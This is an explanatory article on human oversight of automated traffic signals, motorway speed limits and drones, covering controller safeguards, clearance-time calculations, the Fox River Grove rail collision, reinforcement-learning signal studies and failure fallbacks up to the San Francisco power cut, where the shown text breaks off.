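# Human oversight of AI-driven traffic control and autonomous drones: the safeguards and where they fail

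## What do these systems decide, and what is left for people to decide?

Automated traffic control uses software to run signals, signs and flight paths from live measurements, without waiting for a person at each step. City engineers were already doing this in the 1970s, using computers that adjusted the length of green lights at junctions based on detectors in the road. The method has since spread to motorway speed limits and to drones that carry parcels or inspect power lines. In all these settings, the software acts too often for anyone to check every action. Human oversight here means setting the system's limits, watching it and taking over when it goes wrong, and finding out afterwards what it did.

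### Green lights, speed limits and flight paths

At a junction, the software chooses which traffic gets a green light and for how long. Engineers group movements that can safely run together, such as the two opposing streams on a main road, into a signal phase. A conventional controller runs the phases in a set order. Adaptive signal control software changes the green times or the phase order based on live traffic measurements.

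On a motorway, a variable speed limit system decides what limit the electronic signs show. It lowers the limit when traffic slows or fog comes down, so that drivers reach the hazard at a lower speed. Most of these systems follow fixed rules, but in Tennessee a machine-learning system has set limits on a motorway open to traffic.

A drone's software decides whether the aircraft holds its route, climbs over an obstacle, turns back or lands. Much of this flying is beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so the person on the ground responsible for the flight can't see the drone directly.

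| Decision | Typical interval | Data | Who can intervene | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which traffic gets green, and for how long | Seconds | Loops in the road, cameras, radar, sometimes LiDAR (laser ranging); requests from buses and emergency vehicles | Operators in a traffic management centre; a technician or police officer at the junction | Flashing red on every approach (US practice) |
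| What speed limit a sign shows | About half a minute to a few minutes | Speed and density of traffic, weather, reports of incidents | Operators in a traffic management centre | Blank sign or the road's ordinary limit, provided that the road ahead is clear |
| Where a drone flies or lands | Fractions of a second to avoid a collision; longer for a change of route | Satellite position, onboard sensors, battery level, positions of other aircraft | A remote pilot or supervisor, while the radio link holds | On the ground, motors off, away from people |

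A safe state is a condition that a failing system can enter and hold with little added danger. A fallback is the simpler mode or procedure that the system switches to when its normal control fails, and it need not be a full stop. An adaptive junction that loses its cameras can return to a fixed timetable, which wastes some time but leaves drivers with ordinary working lights. *Semáforos inteligentes*, a Portuguese article on AI signals from Pplware, lists an automatic return to fixed times after a failure or cyberattack among the conditions for using the technology, along with operators ready to step in. For worse faults, separate hardware called a conflict monitor forces the lights into flashing mode.

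### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each action before it happens. Miovision, a supplier of signal technology, sells an assistant called Mateo that works this way. The company's chief executive writes in *Breaking Down the Barriers to AI Adoption in Traffic Engineering* (McBride, 2026) that Mateo cannot log into a controller or send a timing plan to the street. It searches the data for a junction that performs badly and suggests a cause and a remedy. A professional engineer then reviews the reasoning and makes the change.

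Human approval is workable for a timing plan that stays in force for months, but not for each change of the lights. A junction with four phases and a 90-second cycle changes phase 3,840 times a day, so a city with a thousand such junctions would need nearly four million approvals daily.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Brisbane has chosen this arrangement for a six-month pilot, due to start in early 2027, at 37 of its busiest junctions. *Австралия выделит средства на проект по управлению светофорами с помощью ИИ* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian agency's account of a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes cameras that recognise cars, buses, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and software that uses this information to work out the best sequence of signals. Operators in the city's transport centre keep control of the system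 and can set priorities among these road users.

People are out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can stop it in time. The clearest example is a drone that has lost its radio or data connection to the operator. The aircraft then follows the procedure in its software, and the pilot on the ground can only watch a screen.

These labels describe individual decisions better than whole installations. An operator in Brisbane will be on the loop for priorities, since a policy of favouring buses lasts long enough for someone to notice its effects and reverse it. The same operator is effectively out of the loop when a single green light ends four seconds early. A claim that a system is "under human control" therefore means little until one knows which of its decisions a person can change.

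### Before, during and after

People can exercise oversight at three moments, and the speed of the software determines how much each can achieve.

Before deployment, people set the system's limits and goals. Some of these are engineering decisions, such as the shortest green a pedestrian may get or the length of the all-red interval that clears the junction between conflicting movements. Others are political. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) gives the example of a junction by a school at half past eight, with a queue of cars, a full school bus, children waiting to cross and a cyclist. Software that minimises delay will favour someone, depending on how it counts. If it counts vehicles, the bus weighs as much as one car, but if it counts people, the bus may go first. The city has to choose how to count when it specifies the system, because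 control room staff can't make that choice afresh every ninety seconds.

While the system is running, people monitor and override it from the traffic management centre, a control room where operators can change signals and signs. This oversight suits problems that last for minutes or hours, such as a crash, a football crowd or a broken camera.

People also review the logs afterwards. Washington, DC, is extending software for this purpose to more than 1,600 signalised junctions after a year-long pilot at more than 50, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *DDOT Uses Data Analytics to Advance Smart Signal Operations Across Washington, DC* (2026). The platform measures how junctions perform, and the department uses the results when it decides signal timing. These reviews need staff as well as data. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) surveyed state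 transport departments about similar tools and asked about staff capabilities and institutional support as well as the technology.

As these systems make decisions faster, people have less opportunity to intervene in real time. A person who can't stop an unsafe green light in time can still set a rule beforehand that forbids it, or find it in the records afterward.

### Rules, learning and cameras

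Cities and suppliers use "AI" for at least three different arrangements at a junction, and what an engineer can check differs among them.

The older adaptive systems are rule-based automation. SCOOT, which British researchers developed in the 1970s, estimates queues from detectors upstream of the junction. Shortly before each light change, it moves the change a few seconds earlier or later if its traffic model predicts that this will reduce delay. SCATS, from Sydney, measures how fully traffic uses each green and adjusts the next cycle. Both use formulas that engineers wrote, not ones learned by trial and error, so engineers can work out from the detector data why a particular green lasted as long as it did.

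In learned control, software learns how to choose actions through training instead of following a formula someone wrote. The usual method in research is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions, mostly in a simulator, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, such as shorter queues. The result is typically a neural network whose choices engineers can test but can't read off as a rule, so designers may add a safety guard, a fixed rule that checks or replaces the network's output before it takes effect.

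Computer vision is often the only learned part of these systems. In a presentation on the SCATS training site, engineers propose an AI detector that measures the size of a group of pedestrians, while a rule in the signal controller extends the walk time to match. SCATS trial notes describe a similar crossing, where the pedestrian green lengthens in steps as occupancy passes four thresholds, which helps when a ferry unloads. The notes leave AI-driven timing to future trials. The New South Wales Government's *Wait less, walk safer* nevertheless uses the phrase "AI trial" for a crossing at Manly Wharf in Sydney, where infrared cameras detect pedestrians. An error in such a system is likely to be a miscount, so engineers know to check the detector, but a miscount can still hurt someone if the camera misses a slow walker.

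A good deal of optimisation falls between these because it is neither a simple rule nor learned. Surtrac, a system in Pittsburgh, treats approaching vehicles as jobs and computes a schedule for them. Mirjalili cites a 25 per cent cut in travel time in its pilot. Its developers reasonably call it AI, but it doesn't learn its behaviour through training as a reinforcement learner does.

### How far adoption has gone

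Ordinary adaptive control is well established in the United States but covers few junctions. USDOT's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports a 2023 federal survey in which 36 per cent of state highway districts and 21 per cent of local agencies that run signals used it. Of those users, 86 per cent of the districts and 55 per cent of the local agencies had it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. The department counted all adaptive control together, so learned control can account for only part of this use, and probably a small part.

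AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations* reports that 77.3 per cent named traffic management and optimisation as a critical area for AI in a survey by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). This figure reflects where respondents think AI could matter, and does not show that three quarters of the states let AI control their traffic signals. The survey, which is online as a dashboard, has 76 responses from 51 state transport departments. Some departments must therefore have answered more than once, so the percentages probably count respondents rather than states.

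According to McBride's reading of the same dashboard, 27.9 per cent of agencies report using generative AI, 21.3 per cent computer vision and expert systems, and 13.7 per cent platforms for data analytics and machine learning. The percentages could also be shares of all the tools that respondents named. McBride has a product to sell, but his conclusion that AI in state departments is for now mostly language tools and office automation does little to promote his industry. *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025), a broader account from NOCoE, the US centre that supports road operations staff, says departments are still evaluating the benefits of AI as they begin to deploy it more widely.

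The software that state officials describe in their own systems tends to advise people. At the meeting where AASHTO presented the survey, Darran Anderson of the Texas transport department said that humans must make the final decisions. He gave the example of software that watches all the traffic cameras in Austin at once, which he said cut the response time to crashes by five to eleven minutes. There are exceptions at the local level, such as an AI-based controller that has run one busy junction in San Anselmo, California, in real time. USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that it cut time spent in traffic by about 30 per cent.

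Beijing has gone further towards letting software act. Most accounts of its AI signals in Haidian district go back to one item on the business channel of the state broadcaster CCTV. 环球网's *AI红绿灯,来了!堵车时,绿灯会变长* (2026) reproduces that item, and 人民網日本語版's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) summarises it. The system is live at 19 junctions, where it analyses flows and queues, generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when the junction is congested. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) describes these adjustments as autonomous. If the 15 seconds is a hard cap, people have kept a meaningful limit on how far the software can extend any single green.

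The project's draft plan, *海淀区双智城市交通示范应用场景项目方案*, came from 中关村科学城管委会, the body that runs the district's technology zone. It called for at least 25 junctions by December 2025, with AI picking the best of at least 100 candidate plans for each junction every ten seconds. The 19 junctions reported in June 2026 are fewer than the draft required, although the final contract may have differed. The broadcaster CCTV reported that speeds rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent at 13 of them, but it did not compare them with junctions that kept their old timings.

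Another Beijing district, Tongzhou, also lets software set the timings. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, a case study for a United Nations initiative on smart cities, describe three modes:

- off-peak, each junction adapts by itself;
- between off-peak and peak, linked greens carry vehicles through three or four junctions after one stop;
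- at the peak, the system adjusts the whole area together and diverts traffic at its edge.

They report that average speeds rose by 15.6 per cent, but they cite only two government home pages, so readers cannot check the figure. They also concede that the system needs more complete data and more flexibility in special situations, when an operator would most want to step in.

Shanghai is the largest of the Chinese examples and the hardest to classify. Its police had a "traffic congestion management model" at 360 junctions by the end of 2025, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports a 12.9 per cent gain in average speed. 杨 (2026), reporting on the same press conference, gives a rise from 21.87 to 24.53 kilometres per hour, which is closer to 12 per cent. 杨 also gives a target of more than 1,800 junctions by the end of October 2026.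 The police say the model recommends solutions and has a preliminary ability to generate signal plans. That is closer to advice than what Haidian reports, though if officers routinely accept the plans, the system differs little from an automatic one.

Australia's junction trial is much smaller and more radical in design. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), dated 6 July, announces that the council, north of Brisbane, will replace the controller at one junction in the suburb of Petrie. Instead of using fixed phases, the new controller handles each movement separately and decides for itself what to serve next. An engineer can check fixed phases by inspecting a short list of permitted combinations. Without phases, the engineer has to specify which movements must never run together and rely on the controller to apply that rule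 in every combination it assembles. The council is also shortening the transition between conflicting movements, while keeping what it calls safe margins. People made that decision in advance, and it affects safety more directly than most of the software's choices will.

iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI for traffic* adds that the site gets four cameras and two LiDAR sensors and keeps its old loops. The cameras identify objects and the controller determines the light sequence. The council refers to "both AI and advanced algorithms", so it is unclear how much of the choice of lights is learned. The supplier, Swarco, promises waits more than 10 per cent shorter, according to Information Age's *AI powered traffic lights to free up congested roads*. That figure is a forecast, as are Brisbane's figures of up to 15 per cent off travel times and up to 12 per cent fewer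 rear-end collisions. The junction was due to go live later in 2026 and run for twelve months, with more complex sites to follow until early 2029.

### Where a failed system comes to rest

Junctions are a relatively safe place to try automated control because they have a workable fallback. If control fails, the lights can flash red in every direction, and drivers stop and take turns. Traffic moves slowly and the risk is somewhat higher than with working lights, but the junction can run this way for hours until a technician arrives. A motorway sign can go blank if its control fails, but this is less safe because traffic keeps moving at speed towards whatever the sign was warning about.

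A drone in the air has no such resting condition. A multirotor can hover only while its battery lasts, most winged drones can't hover, and cutting the motors brings a drone down, possibly onto a person. Because a drone has to land somewhere even if its battery runs low or its radio link fails, its operator has to think about landing places before take-off.

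## What stops adaptive software from showing dangerous signals?

Adaptive software can only request signal changes from a controller in a roadside cabinet, which carries them out only if they fit the rules engineers have stored there. Separately, the conflict monitor checks the lamps for conflicting greens, which would send two streams of traffic into each other's path. Both devices are older than learned signal control and work the same way whether a request comes from a neural network or a 1970s formula. They are designed to prevent conflicting greens, and they do far less about timings that break no rule but still put someone in danger.

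### From the optimiser to the lamp

Suppose the main road has a green light, nine cars are waiting on the side road, and the software calculates that switching now would reduce the total delay. Depending on the system, the software sends the controller a request for a particular phase, a command to end the current green, or new green times for the whole cycle.

The controller checks the software's request against its list of permitted phase combinations. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, describe a layout that matches US controllers in the field. Eight numbered phases cover the through and left-turn movements of a four-way junction, and the controller runs two at a time. Of the 28 possible pairs, the layout permits only eight. Both active main-road phases must also end before any side-road phase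 can begin.

The controller then applies its timers. It waits if the main road's green has not reached its minimum length, or if pedestrians who just had a walk signal have not had time to finish crossing. It then shows yellow to the main road, red in every direction for a second or two, and green to the side road. The software determines when this sequence starts, but it can't skip a step.

The conflict monitor checks the signals independently of the controller. It measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps and compares the result with its own table of permitted combinations, which a technician sets on a physical card. A software bug or cyberattack that alters the controller's list therefore does not change the monitor's table. If conflicting greens appear together, or an approach shows no signal, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and switches them to a simple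 flasher.

NEMA, the association of US electrical equipment makers, calls this device a malfunction management unit in TS 2, a standard that many American signal cabinets follow. The unit also reacts when a yellow light is missing or far too short. In Europe, EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers, including protection against conflicting greens. When signals fail at a European junction, they often go dark or flash amber, and drivers then follow the priority signs.

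American rules let a conflict monitor switch signals to flashing immediately, because showing two conflicting greens, even for the few seconds of a normal yellow, would be more dangerous than skipping the yellow. In normal operation, FDOT, Florida's transport department, requires a steady yellow between green and red. Caltrans (2026), the California department, allows planned changes to flashing mode only at set points in the cycle, such as the end of the red that both directions of the main road share. A conflict monitor may start the flashing at any point, and FDOT (2018) requires that change to happen with no clearance interval. A driver approaching on green can therefore meet a flashing red without warning.

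The Texas Department of Transportation's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red on every approach after a malfunction and warns that mixing flash types can confuse drivers. Florida's manual also includes a mode in which the main road flashes yellow. FHWA, the US highway agency, interpreted the 2009 edition of the national Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) as recommending, but not requiring, a monitor on temporary and portable signals.

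### How long yellow, red and walking time must last

A yellow light has to give every approaching driver a workable choice. A driver travelling at speed v takes a reaction time t and then brakes at a comfortable rate a, so the car covers vt + v²/(2a) before it stops. Anyone closer to the stop line than that has to keep going, and the yellow must last long enough for them to reach the line. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the yellow time on level ground:

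Y = t + v/(2a)

A car that crosses the line just as the yellow ends still has to clear the junction. If W is the width of the junction and L the length of the car, the all-red time is:

R = (W + L)/v

The pedestrian clearance time is the width of the crossing divided by walking speed.

In this example, traffic moves at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Drivers react in one second and brake at 3 metres per second squared. The junction is 20 metres wide, a car is 6 metres long, and pedestrians cross 15 metres of side road at 1.2 metres per second.

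- Yellow: 1 + 13.9/(2 × 3) = 3.3 seconds
- All-red: (20 + 6)/13.9 = 1.9 seconds
- Pedestrian clearance: 15/1.2 = 12.5 seconds

If the software requests a green light for the side road just as the walk signal ends, and the controller runs these intervals one after another, the side road gets it 17.7 seconds later.

An optimiser would gain a lot by trimming the yellow and all-red times, which add up to almost 21 seconds, nearly a quarter of a 90-second cycle with four phases. But if it cut the yellow to 2.5 seconds, a car would cover only 35 metres in that time and would need 46 metres to stop. A driver between those two distances from the line when the yellow appeared could neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the red.

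Engineers call this stretch the dilemma zone. Caltrans (2026) uses the term more loosely, for fast drivers who struggle to decide whether to stop. On fast rural roads, engineers typically place extra detectors upstream so that the yellow starts less often while a car is in the zone. The length of the yellow also matters on ordinary roads. FHWA credits well-timed yellows with 36 to 50 per cent less red-light running and 12 per cent fewer injury crashes.

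For these reasons the usual division of labour gives the software the greens and leaves the clearance times to engineers.

| Setting | Example | What adaptive software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Next phase | Side road after main road | Choose among permitted combinations |
| Length of green | 10 to 60 seconds | Choose within the limits |
| Minimum and maximum green | 10 and 60 seconds | Nothing |
| Yellow | 3.3 seconds | Nothing |
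| All-red | 1.9 seconds | Nothing |
| Pedestrian clearance | 12.5 seconds | Never shorten it; a detector rule may extend it for slow walkers |

Adaptive software can change the length of the yellow in one indirect way, by picking a different timing plan from a library. NCUTCD (2004), the committee that advises on the US manual, recommended a yellow of about 3 to 6 seconds and a red clearance of no more than 6, and allowed both to differ between timing plans at the same junction. The software can only switch to a yellow that an engineer has already approved for the plan it picks.

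### What the hardware cannot detect

The formulas are based on a typical car and a typical pedestrian. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second who enters the example junction at the last moment of yellow is only about halfway across when the all-red ends. Someone who walks at 0.7 metres per second and sets out as the walk signal ends is still 2.6 metres from the kerb when the side road's signal turns green. The conflict monitor does not react, because the lamps show permitted colours throughout.

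Missed detections cause similar trouble. If a camera misses a pedestrian, the controller gives no walk signal, or gives one without the extra time. A car on the side road can also wait indefinitely if no detector registers it, because many controllers keep the main road on green until one does. Engineers can prevent this with a setting called recall, which gives the side road a green light in every cycle, even if nothing has been detected there. When the side road is empty, recall stops main-road traffic unnecessarily, which adaptive control was meant to avoid.

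The monitor also has no information about where a queue ends. If a red light ahead leaves cars standing across a railway line, every lamp may still be working correctly.

### The Fox River Grove collision

On 25 October 1995 a commuter train struck a school bus waiting at a red light in Fox River Grove, Illinois, killing seven of the bus's 35 passengers. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, published its findings in *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996). The junction had a rule-based controller, not AI. It used wire loops in the road and ran a fixed sequence when a train approached.

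The side road, Algonquin Road, crossed the tracks just before it met a main road, US 14. The state had widened US 14 in 1989, which left 28.5 feet (8.7 metres) between the nearer rail and the stop line. The bus was 38 feet long. Its driver, a substitute on an unfamiliar route, crossed the tracks towards the red light because she believed she had to reach the sensor to turn it green. She stopped with the back of the bus about three feet inside the path of the train.

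Engineers had planned for vehicles queuing on the tracks. When the railway's equipment detected a train, it signalled the traffic light controller, which ended the green on US 14 and gave Algonquin Road a green so that vehicles could drive off the tracks. Until October 1994 this normally took six seconds.

That month the state replaced the controllers to coordinate three neighbouring junctions. In the new mode, every weekday daytime green for US 14 came with a walk signal across Algonquin Road, whether or not anyone had pressed the button. The train sequence then had to allow time for pedestrians to finish crossing, even if nobody was there.

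| Step after the train signal | Before October 1994 | From October 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian clearance | None, unless someone had pressed the button | 12 seconds |
| Yellow for US 14 | 4.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| All-red | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Algonquin Road gets green after | 6 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Green left before the train, with a 20-second warning | 14 seconds | 2 seconds |

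The railway's system had to give at least 20 seconds of warning. A warning of 20 to 24 seconds gave Algonquin Road two to six seconds of green before the train arrived. The NTSB calculated that the bus driver needed about 4.4 seconds: 2.56 to notice the green light and react, and 1.8 to move the bus off the tracks. By then, shouts from passengers who had seen the train had drawn her attention to the back of the bus.

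Each interval was defensible by itself. The technician set the 12-second pedestrian clearance by dividing the width of the road by four feet per second, the walking speed in the MUTCD at the time. The same manual allowed engineers to shorten that clearance when a train was coming, because of the relative hazards. The state's 1988 design guideline recommended running the pedestrian and vehicle clearances at the same time. That change alone would have started the green after 12 seconds instead of 18.

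Between January and late September 1995, the state's contractor answered 12 maintenance calls about the signals at this crossing and a neighbouring junction. Some of the calls were about the missing green when the gates were down. In September a train hit a pickup truck at the crossing. The contractor repaired the faults he found, and each time he found the timing sequence operating as programmed. He was checking the signals against their program, which was itself at fault. He had never inspected them while the 70-mile-an-hour trains were running, when the green was shortest.

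On the morning of the collision, the local police chief and a state signal engineer were sitting in a parked car at the junction, watching the lights. They had just seen the queue clear ahead of two trains. The eastbound one had stopped at the station first, but the next eastbound train was an express. The engineer was fully on the loop, with a clear view of the junction and a laptop connected to the signals, but changing the program would have taken several minutes and he could do nothing useful in 20 seconds.

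The NTSB concluded that the signal hardware "conformed to design standards and operated as intended", but that the system gave traffic too little time to clear the tracks. The conflict monitor did put the junction into flashing mode that morning, but state officials thought an electrical fault had triggered it after the bus was thrown against a signal post.

The investigators put most of the blame on the state transport department, which had not recognised the short space beyond the tracks or the short green light, and on the school district, which had not identified the hazard on its route. They also criticised communication between the state and the railway. Two weeks before the collision, the railway had lowered a timer setting from 30 to 25 without telling the state. This shortened the warning by only about a second for a train at 70 miles an hour, but state engineers had been reading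 the setting as the actual warning time. The NTSB recommended recorders on both signal systems and regular joint inspections.

The 1994 upgrade was meant to improve traffic flow, but as a side effect it lengthened an emergency sequence. Adaptive software changes a junction's state far more often than a new controller does. Before switching it on, engineers need to time the train sequence from the worst state the software can leave the lights in, using the shortest warning the railway guarantees.

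### What learned control adds

Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, reviewed research on reinforcement learning for traffic signals. The software most often bases its choice on the length of the queue in each lane, and the choice is usually the next phase and its duration. Because clearing one junction can jam the next, the software has to value an action by its later consequences as well as its immediate reward. One standard method estimates a value Q for taking action a in state s:

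Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is the best action available there. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. After training, the software picks the action with the highest Q.

This equation accounts for collisions or stranded pedestrians only if a designer includes them in the reward or forbids the actions that cause them. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed a signal controller based on reinforcement learning. They listed four obstacles to deployment: unreliable detection, communication failures between junctions, the difficulty of proving compliance with standards, and the needs of road users other than cars.

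Kwesiga and colleagues keep their software compliant by letting it choose only among the eight permitted pairs of phases. It can't change the minimum green or clearance times, and a filter removes any choice that the current state of the signals rules out, a technique known as action masking. These limits prevent conflicting greens even if the network is badly trained, though it can still produce long queues.

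They then tested how well the training carries over to different traffic. One model was trained on a single pattern of demand, A, and another on three, A, B and C. They compared both with actuated control, the ordinary rule-based method that extends or ends a green light when detectors register vehicles, and optimised its timings afresh for each test pattern. This is a harder test than the fixed timetable that many earlier studies used. On pattern A, both models beat actuated control on every movement. The model trained on A alone cut average delay by 11 to 30 per cent, depending on the movement, and the other did about as well.

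Neither model was trained on pattern D, the pattern least like A. On D, the model trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both going straight and turning left. The model trained on three patterns still did better than actuated control on most movements, but it also had the advantage of training on a pattern closer to D. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means identical, D is 0.603 away from A but only 0.349 away from B, one of the three patterns. The result supports training on varied traffic, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle demand unlike anything in its training set, such as an evacuation or the closure of a nearby bridge.

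Even with the better model, delays on pattern D rose slightly for the northbound and southbound left turns, which each had 60 vehicles an hour. A movement with few vehicles has little weight because the reward adds up delay over all vehicles. The reward doesn't count pedestrians.

The researchers simulated all of this in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, at one invented junction without right turns. They left the simulated drivers' behaviour at its default settings and kept demand between half of the junction's capacity and slightly above capacity. They assumed accurate vehicle counts and left sensor failure to future work. A city could reasonably use the study to choose training data, but the study doesn't show how such a controller behaves when a camera fails.

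### Checking a choice before the yellow starts

Cameras miss vehicles in rain, glare and the shadow of a lorry, and a controller can't take back a yellow once it has started. In the preprint *UCATSC*, independent researchers Bodagala and Bodagala (2026) propose a layer that allows for this uncertainty before it changes the lights. UCATSC chooses each phase using an explicit traffic model and a set of rules rather than learning from rewards, so an engineer can trace why it made a particular choice.

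Every second, the software converts the camera's counts into a range of likely queue lengths for each movement. If the camera counts six cars and normally detects 60 per cent of them, the best estimate is ten. The software also estimates how fast vehicles are arriving and tracks how long each movement has gone without service. It then lists the actions that the signal rules allow, such as keeping the current green or ending it, and predicts what each would do to traffic over the next 30 seconds.

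The program applies two hard limits before choosing an action. For any action that would start a yellow, it draws 512 random samples of the approaching cars' speeds and distances, to reflect measurement error. If a car would end up in the dilemma zone in more than 5 per cent of the samples, it delays the yellow. It also rejects any action that would leave a movement unserved for more than 120 seconds. Of the remaining actions, it picks the one with the lowest sum of predicted queues and a penalty for switching. The calculation takes about a millisecond. The yellow and all-red times stay fixed, at three seconds and one second in the simulations.

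In the eight main test scenarios, also run in SUMO, UCATSC caught no cars in the dilemma zone. A simple method that always serves the longest queue caught 1.44 cars per thousand phase endings, and a reinforcement learner caught 0.53. Fixed-time control also caught none, but its delay averaged 19.2 seconds per vehicle, compared with 14.9 for UCATSC. Without its dilemma-zone check, UCATSC caught 1.24 cars per thousand phase endings and saved only 0.02 seconds of delay. If the tradeoff were the same on a real street, there would be no case for leaving the check out.

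The check made more difference when the cameras performed badly. In one scenario, the simulated cameras repeatedly lost sight of east-west traffic in bursts, and the longest-queue method caught about 122 cars per thousand phase endings, while UCATSC still caught none. Correcting the counts for missed vehicles cut delay for the half-hidden east-west traffic from 22.6 to 18.4 seconds, but raised the average for all traffic from 20.8 to 23.8 seconds. A city should choose knowingly between this fairer service and the lower average delay.

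In one test with heavy north-south traffic, the researchers removed two safeguards against starving the side road, their own waiting limit and a 60-second maximum green. The side road then went as long as 1,881 seconds, more than half an hour, without a green, although every signal was legal. With both safeguards in place, the longest gap was 64 seconds. In a similar test where they removed only the waiting limit, it was 68 seconds. The maximum green, which ordinary controllers have had for decades, therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

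Bodagala and Bodagala also added their dilemma-zone check to the reinforcement learner as a safety guard. In the two scenarios where they tried this, violations fell from 1.52 per thousand to zero, and average delay rose from 137 seconds to 138, compared with 18 for UCATSC. They conclude that adding a filter to a learned policy is no substitute for building the limits into the planning. Their figures point to a narrower conclusion, that a guard can block dangerous choices but can't fix a poor policy, since the learner's delays were already very long without the guard and barely changed with it.

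The zeros hold only within the model's assumptions. The program has to assume how often the cameras miss a vehicle and how large their errors are, and if the real cameras are worse, the true risk can exceed 5 per cent. The sampling covers errors in a car's measured speed and position, so it helps little if the camera misses the car altogether. The guarantee on waiting times also requires at least one action that satisfies all the limits. The only physical test used a small-scale model of a junction under a fixed camera. It showed that the image processing could feed the controller, but the researchers say it does not validate safety on a street.

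In an extended simulation with three junctions close together, the learner served only 830 vehicles, while fixed-time control and UCATSC each served about 2,210. The learner's average delay was under three seconds, but that average counted only the vehicles that got through. UCATSC roughly halved the delay of fixed-time control, from 69 seconds to 36. But it also let the short roads between the junctions fill beyond 85 per cent of their capacity for an average of 49 seconds per run, which fixed-time control never did. UCATSC's penalty for sending cars into a nearly full road was too weak to keep the queues from building up.

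## What happens when signals lose power, data or security?

The limits on adaptive software hold only while a junction has electricity, a working controller and accurate traffic data. When it loses one of these, it falls back to a simpler mode. If a detector fails, the signals still show ordinary lights. If the controller fails, they flash, and if the power fails, they go dark and drivers have to take turns. In December 2025, a power cut left about a third of San Francisco relying on this last fallback.

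### From a failed detector to a dark junction

The table lists failures from the mildest to the most serious, but a power cut can take a junction straight to the last row.

| What fails | What the junction does | Who finds out, and how | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector | Puts that approach on recall, with a green in every cycle | The control room, if its software checks detector data; otherwise a driver complains | Months, if nobody checks |
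| The link to the central system | Runs on its own detectors, or on a stored timetable for the time of day | The control room, when the controller stops answering | Until someone repairs the link |
| The controller | Flashes | The control room, if the link still works; otherwise police or the public call | Until a technician arrives and finds the fault |
| Mains power | Runs on batteries if it has them, then goes dark | The control room and the electricity company | About a day for most of San Francisco's outage, two days for the rest |

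A failed detector is easy to miss because the lights still look normal. Controllers therefore check for implausible readings, such as an approach that seems empty all day, and switch that approach to recall. Some adaptive systems substitute counts from the same hour on earlier days. Where a camera extends the crossing time for slow walkers, the cautious default after a failure is the longest time, because the controller can no longer detect who is crossing.

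Such faults can be common. In an Oregon Department of Transportation study, more than half of the loop detectors had performance problems, and the researchers recommended continual monitoring whichever type of detector a city buys. Monitoring is easier with current equipment, which, according to the engineering firm Kittelson, can log signal changes and detections up to ten times a second. An older US government brochure, *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control*, points out that some failures go unnoticed for months without automatic alerts.

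Someone also has to act on an alert. The brochure's rule of thumb is one technician for every 40 to 50 signals, or 20 to 25 technicians for a city with a thousand junctions. Kansas City's Office of the City Auditor found that the city had spent about $2.2 million on a traffic management centre and staffed it with one part-time employee.

The effect of a broken link to the central system depends on where the software runs. If a central computer calculates the timings, the junction stops adapting to its neighbours and uses the plans stored in its own controller. If the software runs in the roadside cabinet, it can carry on with local data. Neighbouring junctions stay coordinated as long as their clocks agree. In both cases, the control room can't monitor or override the junction until the link returns.

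When the conflict monitor forces a junction into flashing mode, a technician usually has to visit, because after a serious fault the lights flash until someone resets the equipment by hand. Batteries can typically keep the signals working for a few hours during a power cut, but many junctions don't have them. A dark signal is harder to notice than a flashing one, particularly at night on an unfamiliar road.

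### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. More than 130,000 customers lost electricity, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Most had power again by midday on Sunday, but some waited until Monday afternoon, far longer than a traffic signal's backup battery normally lasts.

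Drivers in California learn to treat a junction where the signals are out as a four-way stop. This works well on quiet streets, but on a busy multi-lane road it moves far fewer vehicles than signals do, and the queue from one junction soon blocks the next. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that hundreds of police and fire crews went out to direct traffic by hand. The city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

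This fallback depended on road users, including the driverless taxis of Waymo, which Alphabet owns. The taxis' driving software relies on machine learning, but Waymo had set the procedure for dark signals. The car treats the junction as a four-way stop and, in uncertain cases, sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

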